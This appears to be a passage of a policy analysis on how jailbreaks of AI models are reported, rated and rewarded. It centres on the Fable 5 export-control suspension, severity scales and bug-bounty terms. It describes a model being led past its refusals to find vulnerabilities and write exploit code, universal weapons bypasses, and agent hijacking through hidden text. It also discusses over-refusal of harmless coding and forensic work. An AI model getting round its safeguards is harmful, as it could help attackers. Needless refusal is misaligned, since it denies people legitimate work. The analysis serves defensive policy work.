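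New York's RAISE Act originally came much closer to covering bypasses. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a critical failure of technical controls or an unauthorised use of a model could be a reportable incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A universal bypass that unlocked working help with biological weapons could have met that test even if nobody was injured, but not one that produced only rude jokes or useless recipes. The test was close to the capability form of the outcome standard.

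That version also covered harm by a human attacker, but only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amended text largely adopts California's definitions. Developers will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

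The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The word "indirectly" could cover harm that a user causes with the model's help.

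The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death, counted from when they learn of their model's involvement. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. A user's bypass of a refusal does not normally count as such a breach.

| Rule | Bypass alone | Increased risk without injury | Actual harm | Status in December 2026 |
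|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Only for certain deception by the model | Yes, if it fits the definition | In force |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | No | Yes, with demonstrable evidence | Yes, if critical | Replaced before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes, if serious | Voluntary; the AI Act's duties are enforceable |

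The Code does address bypasses outside its incident rules, because developers who sign it agree to make their safeguards robust to attacks, including jailbreaks. The research organisation METR based its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the Code. Under the template, developers assess risks that include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and update their safety reports when those risks change materially. A universal bypass that gave novices substantial help with a weapon could require such an update before anyone used it. But the developer would first have to work out how much help the bypass gave, which takes time, and it might never tell a regulator about a bypass it judged minor.

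## Rating the severity of a jailbreak after the Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Fable 5. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was and had no agreed way to decide. The public lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, one of several proposed.

### The suspension

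Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic describes the model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted defenders in the Project Glasswing programme.

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a more independent account. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but did related work when the researchers asked differently. They then turned its output into scripts for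 testing patches, which took several manual steps.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both models under export controls. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and this was the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

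Willison quotes an Axios report that one option in the talks that followed was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though this might be impossible. That would have been the strictest form of the conduct standard. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on advanced models may sometimes be warranted, but only under "clear rules and consistent standards". He also questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision.

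### Opposite verdicts on the same bypass

The government has given few details of its case. According to CNAS, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had seen only "verbal evidence" of it. Most of the technical detail published since then comes from Anthropic, which wanted its model back on sale.

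The safeguards failed under the conduct standard because Fable 5 did work that they should have blocked, but they held under the capability form of the outcome standard if Anthropic's later tests are right. The company reports that three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. None of these accounts describes any injury or loss, so the safeguards also held under the harm form.

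Anthropic does not explain how it ran the comparison. Finding a flaw is easier if the tester already knows which file contains it, so a weaker model's success in a rerun doesn't quite prove that an attacker could have started with that model. Moussouris's account still makes Anthropic's conclusion more plausible, because publicly known flaws are a poor test of whether a model can find flaws that others cannot.

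The government did not have these results on 12 June. It had a report from a company it trusted about a model that had been public for three days. Let *p* be the chance that the bypass was serious, *D* the damage to expect from a serious bypass while officials checked, and *C* the cost of keeping the model offline for that time. Suspending first makes sense if

p × D > C

Officials also had some reason to take *p* seriously. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

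The argument for suspension weakens as evidence lowers *p*. *C* was also considerable, because security teams lost the model along with everyone else. Moussouris titled her article *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The order also didn't fit the danger very well. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a Canadian hospital lost access.

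### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". That is consistent with FAR.AI's tests in July, which found no universal bypass of Fable 5.

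When the classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Someone who tried Amazon's technique again might therefore get an equivalent answer from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards blocked the request. The fix made a large difference under the conduct standard but probably very little under the capability form.

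It also had a cost, since the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 already had a much larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model. How much a wider margin costs depends on how rare attackers are. In this invented example, users send a million coding requests, of which 100 would help an attack:

| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
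|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 95 of 100 | About 10,000 (1%) |
| Wide margin | 99 of 100 | About 30,000 (3%) |

Widening the margin stops four more harmful requests but also blocks about 20,000 more harmless ones. That could be worth it if those four requests would have helped someone sabotage a power grid, but not if any other model would have answered them.

A wide margin also makes bypasses harder to count. The classifiers should block every request inside the margin, so a tester can get past them without coming near anything dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass was of this kind.

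After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and should not block. They should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware. They should also block "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which security professionals do every day. Anthropic expects to allow many "low-risk dual use" requests but still blocks a large share of them as part of the safety margin. Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, should be allowed.

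Finding a vulnerability counts as low-risk if other models or tools can already find it, and as high-risk if widely available models cannot easily do so. The rule about what Fable 5 should refuse already depends on a judgment about capability gain, so a tester applying the conduct standard has to know what rival models can do.

Exploits are a harder case for Anthropic. It says it blocks their automatic generation and makes no exception for exploits that weaker models could write. By that rule, the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report looks like more than an intrusion into the safety margin. Anthropic could reply that the researchers did part of the work by hand, or that the July list does not describe exactly how the classifiers worked in June. Even so, Anthropic's description of the whole episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" seems a little generous.

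### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

Along with the list, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find its level.

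Capability gain is how far one successful use of the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a human expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Helping only novices scores lower, and most of the biology trials measured that kind of help. The score also falls if the jailbroken model mixes many wrong answers with the right ones, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell them apart.

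If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Anthropic says breadth matters because a general technique lets an attacker repeat the attack at scale and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

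Ease of weaponization measures how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack. The relevant skill is in using language models, not hacking. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs expert prompting and many retries scores low.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes techniques that a standard red-teaming effort would find as falling in between. The score can rise overnight if a confidential technique leaks.

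The total gives a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower. Anthropic lists three reasons for raising it: the jailbreak produced one output dangerous enough to require a response by itself, no fix is expected in the near future, or the jailbreak is worse in combination with other open findings. It isn't clear whether the last reason could raise a finding that stopped at zero. It probably should, since two jailbreaks that add nothing alone can add a lot together, just as two models can.

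The ban on lowering the level makes it harder for a developer to understate a bad result. But someone still has to score the axes, and a zero for capability gain settles the rating before the ban applies.

### Working through Log4Shell

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a great deal of other software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have scored high for capability gain. Its total score might still have been modest, because it would have scored zero for breadth if it worked only on Log4Shell, and zero for discoverability if a trusted tester kept it confidential. Raters can raise the level in such a case, since the first of Anthropic's reasons for doing so covers a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

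Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Mitchell describes two other examples from the draft. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A demonstration of SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases, is rated CJS-0 when it comes from ordinary tutorials.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass, which led the Commerce Department to force the model offline, would be rated CJS-0, the same as the tutorial example. But Anthropic published the scale after the dispute, so this rating is not independent evidence that the company was right.

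### What other scales measure

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The two schemes overlap a good deal:

| What the rater asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help, beyond what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does the technique work on? | Breadth, within cyber | Universality, within and across domains |
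| Does it work only for single answers, or also for long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| How many people could get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

It is useful to add depth to the severity rating, meaning how many steps of a task a jailbreak keeps working for. A technique that gets one forbidden answer may fail when a model has to work through fifty steps, and an attacker who can get the model to do a whole task gains far more than one who gets a paragraph of advice. Anthropic's raters could account for this when they score capability gain, but they might forget to.

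CNAS also differs about who should do the rating. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on models from across the industry and choose a response that matches their severity. Responses would range from patching the jailbreak, to restricting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off public access. In June, the government cut off public access before anyone had settled how severe the bypass was.

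In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own severity scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft, so the industry's scale also mainly applies the outcome standard by measuring the capability a jailbreak provides.

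0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, rates a jailbreak partly by how many models and vendors it affects and how easily an attacker can turn it to new purposes. A technique that works on ten models therefore scores higher than an otherwise equal one that works on a single model. The scale doesn't account for what attackers could do with other tools.

On Anthropic's scale, the same technique might score lower, depending on what raters use as the baseline. Suppose one jailbreak unlocks the same expert-level help from ten rival models on the same day. If raters count what the other nine models do when jailbroken as "already available", the gain for each model is zero, and an industry-wide disaster is rated as ten informational findings. Raters can avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model with other models whose safeguards are working, or by rating the technique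 once for all ten.

In *Beyond CVSS*, the bug bounty company Intigriti proposes rating severity by the kind of harm, including brand damage, the audience and its client's worst case. A bank's chatbot that insulted customers could rate highly by that measure but would score nothing on Anthropic's scale, which covers only cyberattacks.

### Adding up the scores

Adding scores from different axes assumes that a step on one matters as much as a step on another, but each axis only ranks jailbreaks. A 4 for capability gain is worse than a 3, but nobody has established how much worse, or whether the difference equals one step of discoverability.

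There is some case for adding the scores, however. Expected harm is a product of factors such as the number of attackers and the damage each can do, and adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. If every step on every axis made a jailbreak three times as serious, a total of 7 would mean a factor of 3⁷, or 2,187, however the points were spread. The draft needs a special rule for zero gain because multiplying by zero would make the expected harm zero, whereas adding a score of zero leaves the total of the other scores unchanged.

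The trouble starts if the steps differ in size. Suppose, for illustration, that all four axes run from 0 to 4, and compare two invented jailbreaks:

| | Jailbreak P | Jailbreak Q |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | 0 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

Jailbreak P gives experts severe new abilities across many tasks but is secret and hard to use. Jailbreak Q gives a little help with one vulnerability and is nearly public. If each step of capability gain multiplies the danger by ten and each step on any other factor doubles it, P scores 10⁴ × 2³ = 80,000 and Q scores 10 × 2⁶ = 640. P is then 125 times as dangerous, yet both get the same provisional level because their steps add up to the same total. Raters could raise P's level afterwards, but only if they noticed the difference.

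### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Security teams have rated the severity of software flaws for two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and is the usual comparison for the new jailbreak scales. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the designers of the latest version sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, ranked them by severity and converted the ranking into scores.

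Jailbreak raters could do the same with much less work. Four axes with five scores each give 625 combinations, or 500 excluding those with zero gain. Experts could compare them as whole cases and would probably notice that P is worse than Q.

CVSS 4.0 also separates a flaw's own characteristics from facts about current threats and the organisation using the software, and each score's label shows which of these it includes. Anthropic's draft combines everything into one level. Someone who saw only the 2021 and current Log4Shell ratings might think the developer had fixed something. Adding the date and the tools used for comparison would prevent that mistake.

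The date of a severity rating matters because the baseline can change within months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes an open-weight Chinese model that can build complete exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic had announced as a first in its Mythos Preview model five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. A bypass that unlocked the same ability in Fable 5 would probably have scored lower in October than in July.

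Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also draws on two newer systems that security teams use alongside CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, so anyone can later check its estimates against what happened. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to choose an action, such as fixing a flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update.

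In June, the government needed to know how likely misuse was and what to do about it, and a level on Anthropic's scale does not indicate either. Anthropic does plan to link its own response to severity, and it promises to begin preliminary fixes for the worst jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. But none of the four axes measures whether attackers are using a technique, so raters would have to consider that separately.

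### Who gives the score

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has a stake in the rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. A public scale would at least let testers see which axis they and the company disagree on.

Outsiders need the developer's help most when scoring capability gain, because measuring it properly means comparing the jailbroken model with an unrestricted version and with rival models. Scoring also stops if a jailbreak gets a zero on this axis. Independent evaluators with access to the unrestricted model could score capability gain instead of the developer. Anthropic has promised the US government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so CAISI may be able to do this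 for Fable 5's successors.

The companies drafting the scale have their own interests. They include Amazon, whose report led to the suspension, and Microsoft and Google, which sell competing models. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three of the largest developers also plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027. If its members rated one another's jailbreaks instead of their own, they would all still benefit from lenient ratings.

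This kind of bias is fairly easy to test for. Suppose a developer and an independent rater separately score the same 50 jailbreaks. They agree on 26, the developer gives the lower severity level on 20, and the independent rater gives the lower level on four. If neither rater tended to score lower than the other, a split at least that favourable to the developer would happen less than one time in a thousand.

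## How each standard changes what testers and developers do

Testers want payment and credit for the failures they find, while developers want to keep selling their products and have a good safety record. Both will adapt to whatever the standard counts as a failure, so even a standard that measures safeguards well can have bad effects once money depends on it.

### When every bypass counts

A tester paid for each bypass may do best by collecting easy ones. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails. OpenAI (2026) pays $50,000 for a universal bypass in biology, but that is much harder to find. Testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's latest classifiers without finding a universal bypass. Someone who needed that long to win OpenAI's prize would earn about $29 an hour, while someone who found a $500 bypass every ten hours would earn $50 an hour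 with less risk of earning nothing. This comparison is only illustrative, because the ten hours are invented and the 1,736 hours were spent on Anthropic's system rather than OpenAI's.

Easy bypasses are still worth checking, because doing so takes little effort and finds old weaknesses that a developer has left open. 0DIN tests every model against techniques that have worked before and counts those that still do. It had already counted eleven for Fable 5 when the model went offline in June 2026. However, the count doesn't measure danger, since it would be the same whether the techniques produced ransomware or only rude jokes.

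Developers can lower the bypass count by refusing more requests. In the earlier safety-margin example, widening the margin stopped four more harmful requests per million but blocked about 20,000 more harmless ones. A developer judged only on bypasses would widen the margin every time, and would do best by refusing everything. If blocking harmless requests also counts against the developer, widening the margin is worthwhile only if answering one harmful request is more than about 5,000 times as bad as blocking one harmless request.

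Biologists already bear some of this cost, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 left nearly a quarter of BioTIER's harmless requests unanswered.

Security teams have the same problem during emergencies. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to help with forensic work on the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed their response. Bianco, who works for the security research group Cisco Talos, points out that most organisations could not have switched so easily, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. He doesn't estimate how long the delay was or how often such refusals happen.

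Some of these refusals are mistakes and others are policy. Bianco complains about models that won't help decode malware. Anthropic lists reverse-engineering malware as a benign use, so if Fable 5's classifiers block it, that is an error by the company's own rules. Anthropic deliberately blocks exploit development, which security professionals also need, until it can better restrict such work to people it trusts.

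A defender of the conduct standard can reply that developers should keep to their own policies. If a policy lists what a model should answer as well as what it should refuse, unnecessary refusals also violate it, so a developer cannot improve its record by refusing everything. This is a good reply, but the developer writes the policy and could avoid failures by promising very little.

Counting every bypass would also discourage developers from keeping a safety margin, which means blocking some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Getting one of those harmless requests answered is technically a bypass, so a developer could improve its record by shrinking the margin, even though the safeguard would then block fewer harmful requests.

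### When testers have to prove danger

Under the capability form of the outcome standard, a tester who obtains an answer about a virus must show that it is correct and that it adds to what an attacker could already do. Few testers can do this, because it takes expert grading or trials with participants, which nobody could repeat for every bug report. Amazon used at least four experts to grade each plan in its weapons trial, and Anthropic needed 24 participants to measure the effect of a single bypass.

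Proving danger also conflicts with the usual rules of bug hunting. Under Anthropic's security bounty terms of 7 May 2026, researchers must not exploit a flaw "beyond what is minimally required" to show that it exists. Those terms cover flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, but there is even more reason for restraint with weapons. A tester who stops at the first forbidden sentence has little evidence of danger. Continuing until the model gives a full recipe produces better evidence, but also a dangerous document, probably obtained in breach of the developer's usage rules.

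Barton-Cooper faced this problem in October 2025, when he reported a universal bypass to xAI, now SpaceXAI. His email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that he received only an automated reply. The redactions made the email safer to send but would also have made it harder for xAI to judge how good the guidance was.

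Testers may not have clear legal protection either. Meta promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police if it decides, at its sole discretion, that they have followed its bounty terms. Anthropic similarly promises not to take legal action under its security bounty. But that bounty excludes jailbreaks, and Meta's covers only privacy and security problems in its language models. Someone testing whether a model will help with weapons cannot be sure that either promise applies.

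Developers gain by arguing that a bypass wasn't dangerous, and the baseline makes that easier to argue. In October 2023, Google (2023) excluded from its bounty any harm "already possible with other tools", such as answering a harmful question whose answer is already online. The rule is sensible if the other tool is equally good and easy to use. But a company that decides this by itself could reject a report about a model that made a task easy for a novice by pointing to a tool that only an expert can use for the same task.

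If a bypass counts as a failure only once it causes harm, developers have a reason to delay fixing it. The fix costs money immediately and may annoy customers, while the harm may never happen.

Other pressures can outweigh these incentives. Anthropic argued that the Amazon bypass exposed no unique capability, but fixed it anyway while the government's order kept Fable 5 offline.

Supporters of the outcome standard can reply that it directs effort to the bypasses that could do the most harm. In Gray Swan's contest in November, testers produced about 160,000 successful messages. If one specialist spent ten minutes on each, the review would take about 13 years of full-time work. Reviewers therefore have to choose which messages to examine first, and ranking them by possible harm is better than taking them in the order they arrived.

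That is a strong reason to rank reports by danger, but a weaker reason to reject those whose danger nobody has proved. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers should pay for reports of a model trying to help with an obviously very harmful request, even if its answer is inaccurate. A capable model that gets one answer wrong may get the next one right.

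### What current programmes pay for

When Anthropic announced a bounty for jailbreaks in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 and focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the forum post, the maximum is now $35,000, for biological questions.

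OpenAI's terms have changed more. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened in April, offered $25,000 for a prompt that got the model to answer five. In July the company doubled the prize and made the programme permanent.

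The number of questions greatly affects how hard a test is to pass. If a technique has a 90% chance of getting an acceptable answer to each question, and the results are independent, it has a 59% chance of clearing five questions but only a 35% chance of clearing ten. Anthropic has used ten questions in one contest and eight in a later one, so even the two companies' "universal" bypasses are not quite equally hard to achieve.

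These biology bounties avoid one of the main problems with the outcome standard. The developer decides beforehand which questions are dangerous, so a tester only has to get answers and doesn't need a virologist to prove that the answers matter. But the all-or-nothing prize matches the risk poorly. A tester who gets answers to four of five questions receives a smaller award only if OpenAI chooses to give one, although an attacker might need just one of those answers.

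Most other programmes exclude jailbreaks:

| Programme | Date of terms | Does it accept jailbreaks? | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | July 2026 | Universal ones | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, weapons | May 2025 | Universal ones | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber reports on Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | None |
| OpenAI, safety | March 2026 | No | $7,500 |
| Google, AI products | October 2025 | No | $20,000 |
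| Meta, language models | Undated | No, only privacy and security flaws | No maximum given |
| xAI, security | Expired June 2026 | No, but it gives an email address for them | $20,000 |

OpenAI's safety bounty mostly covers agents that take harmful actions. An attack that uses hidden text to hijack a user's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. An attack that worked one time in ten would not qualify, although an attacker who tried it on 20 people would have an 88% chance of at least one success. According to the forum post, only six reports had been rewarded, and recent payouts averaged $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can check because the company doesn't publish the reports it rejects.

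*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's AI bug bounty programme on 6 October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google's view that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google wants users to report these through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried reporting this way and found that they could flag a bad answer but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it.

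The pattern extends beyond the largest developers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. More than a third had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Jailbreaks were in scope in 27% of cases, compared with 90% for model extraction (copying a company's model), possibly because extraction hurts the company itself, while jailbreaks usually hurt other people. Extraction is also easier to define, and companies may prefer to pay for reports of problems they know how to fix.

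### Confidentiality and self-grading

The programmes that do pay for jailbreaks usually require testers to keep their findings confidential. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms from Anthropic's weapons bounty that forbid testers to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. They object that such terms keep the public from learning how often safeguards fail or how long fixes take, and may prevent a tester from warning a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Some skilled testers may also refuse to sign such agreements.

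Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the company was more open about cyber than about weapons because it was under pressure from the Fable 5 suspension.

They overstate the case slightly when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak directly to developers. Anthropic's terms of 7 May give an email address for reporting jailbreaks. But the terms don't offer payment for these reports or clearly extend the company's legal promises to them, so a careful researcher may still not use the address.

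Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. An attacker could use a published technique until the developer fixes it, and fixing a jailbreak can be harder than fixing a software bug. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a fixed embargo of a few months, common in software security, might end too early. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Anthropic fixed the Amazon technique in less than three weeks, which supports their point for narrow bypasses but is weak evidence about universal ones.

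Test questions about weapons also need protection, since an attacker could learn from them which details experts consider important. Neither reason justifies hiding how many serious bypasses a company has already fixed or how long the fixes took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, while keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret.

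They also criticise developers for grading reports of their own failures by unpublished criteria. A tester may spend weeks on a bypass without knowing what would count, and have little recourse if the company rejects it. For security reports, xAI decides rewards at its sole discretion and caps the damages a participant can recover from it at $200.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. They cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later retreated from that position. Its support shows that it worried about liability, but not that any company ignored a report for that reason. Ignoring a report also carries legal risk, because the tester keeps a copy and a court may judge a company more harshly if it was warned and did nothing.

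The outcome standard strengthens this fear because testers must produce the same evidence of danger that a plaintiff would want. A report showing only that the model failed to refuse is less damaging in court, but also less useful to the people deciding what to fix.

### Matching remedies to the problem

Published grading criteria would make it harder for a developer to change the baseline after seeing a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the criteria detailed enough for an expert to tell whether a report qualifies. A company could publish the comparison tools, the date of the baseline and the quality an answer must reach without revealing its weapons questions. The company could still apply good criteria unfairly.

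Independent graders address that problem. Under the same proposal, a tester could appeal to an outside expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in published totals. Who pays the expert matters, because the expert might want future work from the developer. Independent grading also doesn't help testers whose bypasses were never eligible.

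Harmless stand-in tasks reduce the need to create dangerous material. A developer could make its classifiers block a harmless subject, let outsiders try to get past them, and then have its own vetted staff try any successful technique on real weapons questions. More people could take part, and testers would not have to keep dangerous answers as proof. The results would be misleading if the classifiers recognised the stand-in subject more or less reliably than the real one.

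Testers also need legal protection that explicitly covers jailbreaks and doesn't depend entirely on the developer's opinion of their good faith. The protection would need conditions, such as reporting findings promptly and not sharing harmful answers, or an attacker could claim to have been testing. Full protection would need legislation, because a company can promise not to sue but can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges.

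The independent body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to collect jailbreak reports would also grade each report and notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at once. Developers would have a limited time to make fixes. The tester could then publish with credit and collect a bounty funded jointly by the companies. The body would follow the example of CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, although it relies on developers choosing to respond.

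A clearinghouse would make it harder for one company to bury a finding. It would also remove much of the legal advantage of ignoring a report, since someone else would hold a dated copy. But its collection of working bypasses would be a target for criminals. If it published only the number of bypasses for each model, developers would again gain by discouraging testers. Even if it also published severity and time to fix, readers would need to know how much testing each model had received, because a developer that invites thousands of testers will probably receive more serious reports than one that invites none.
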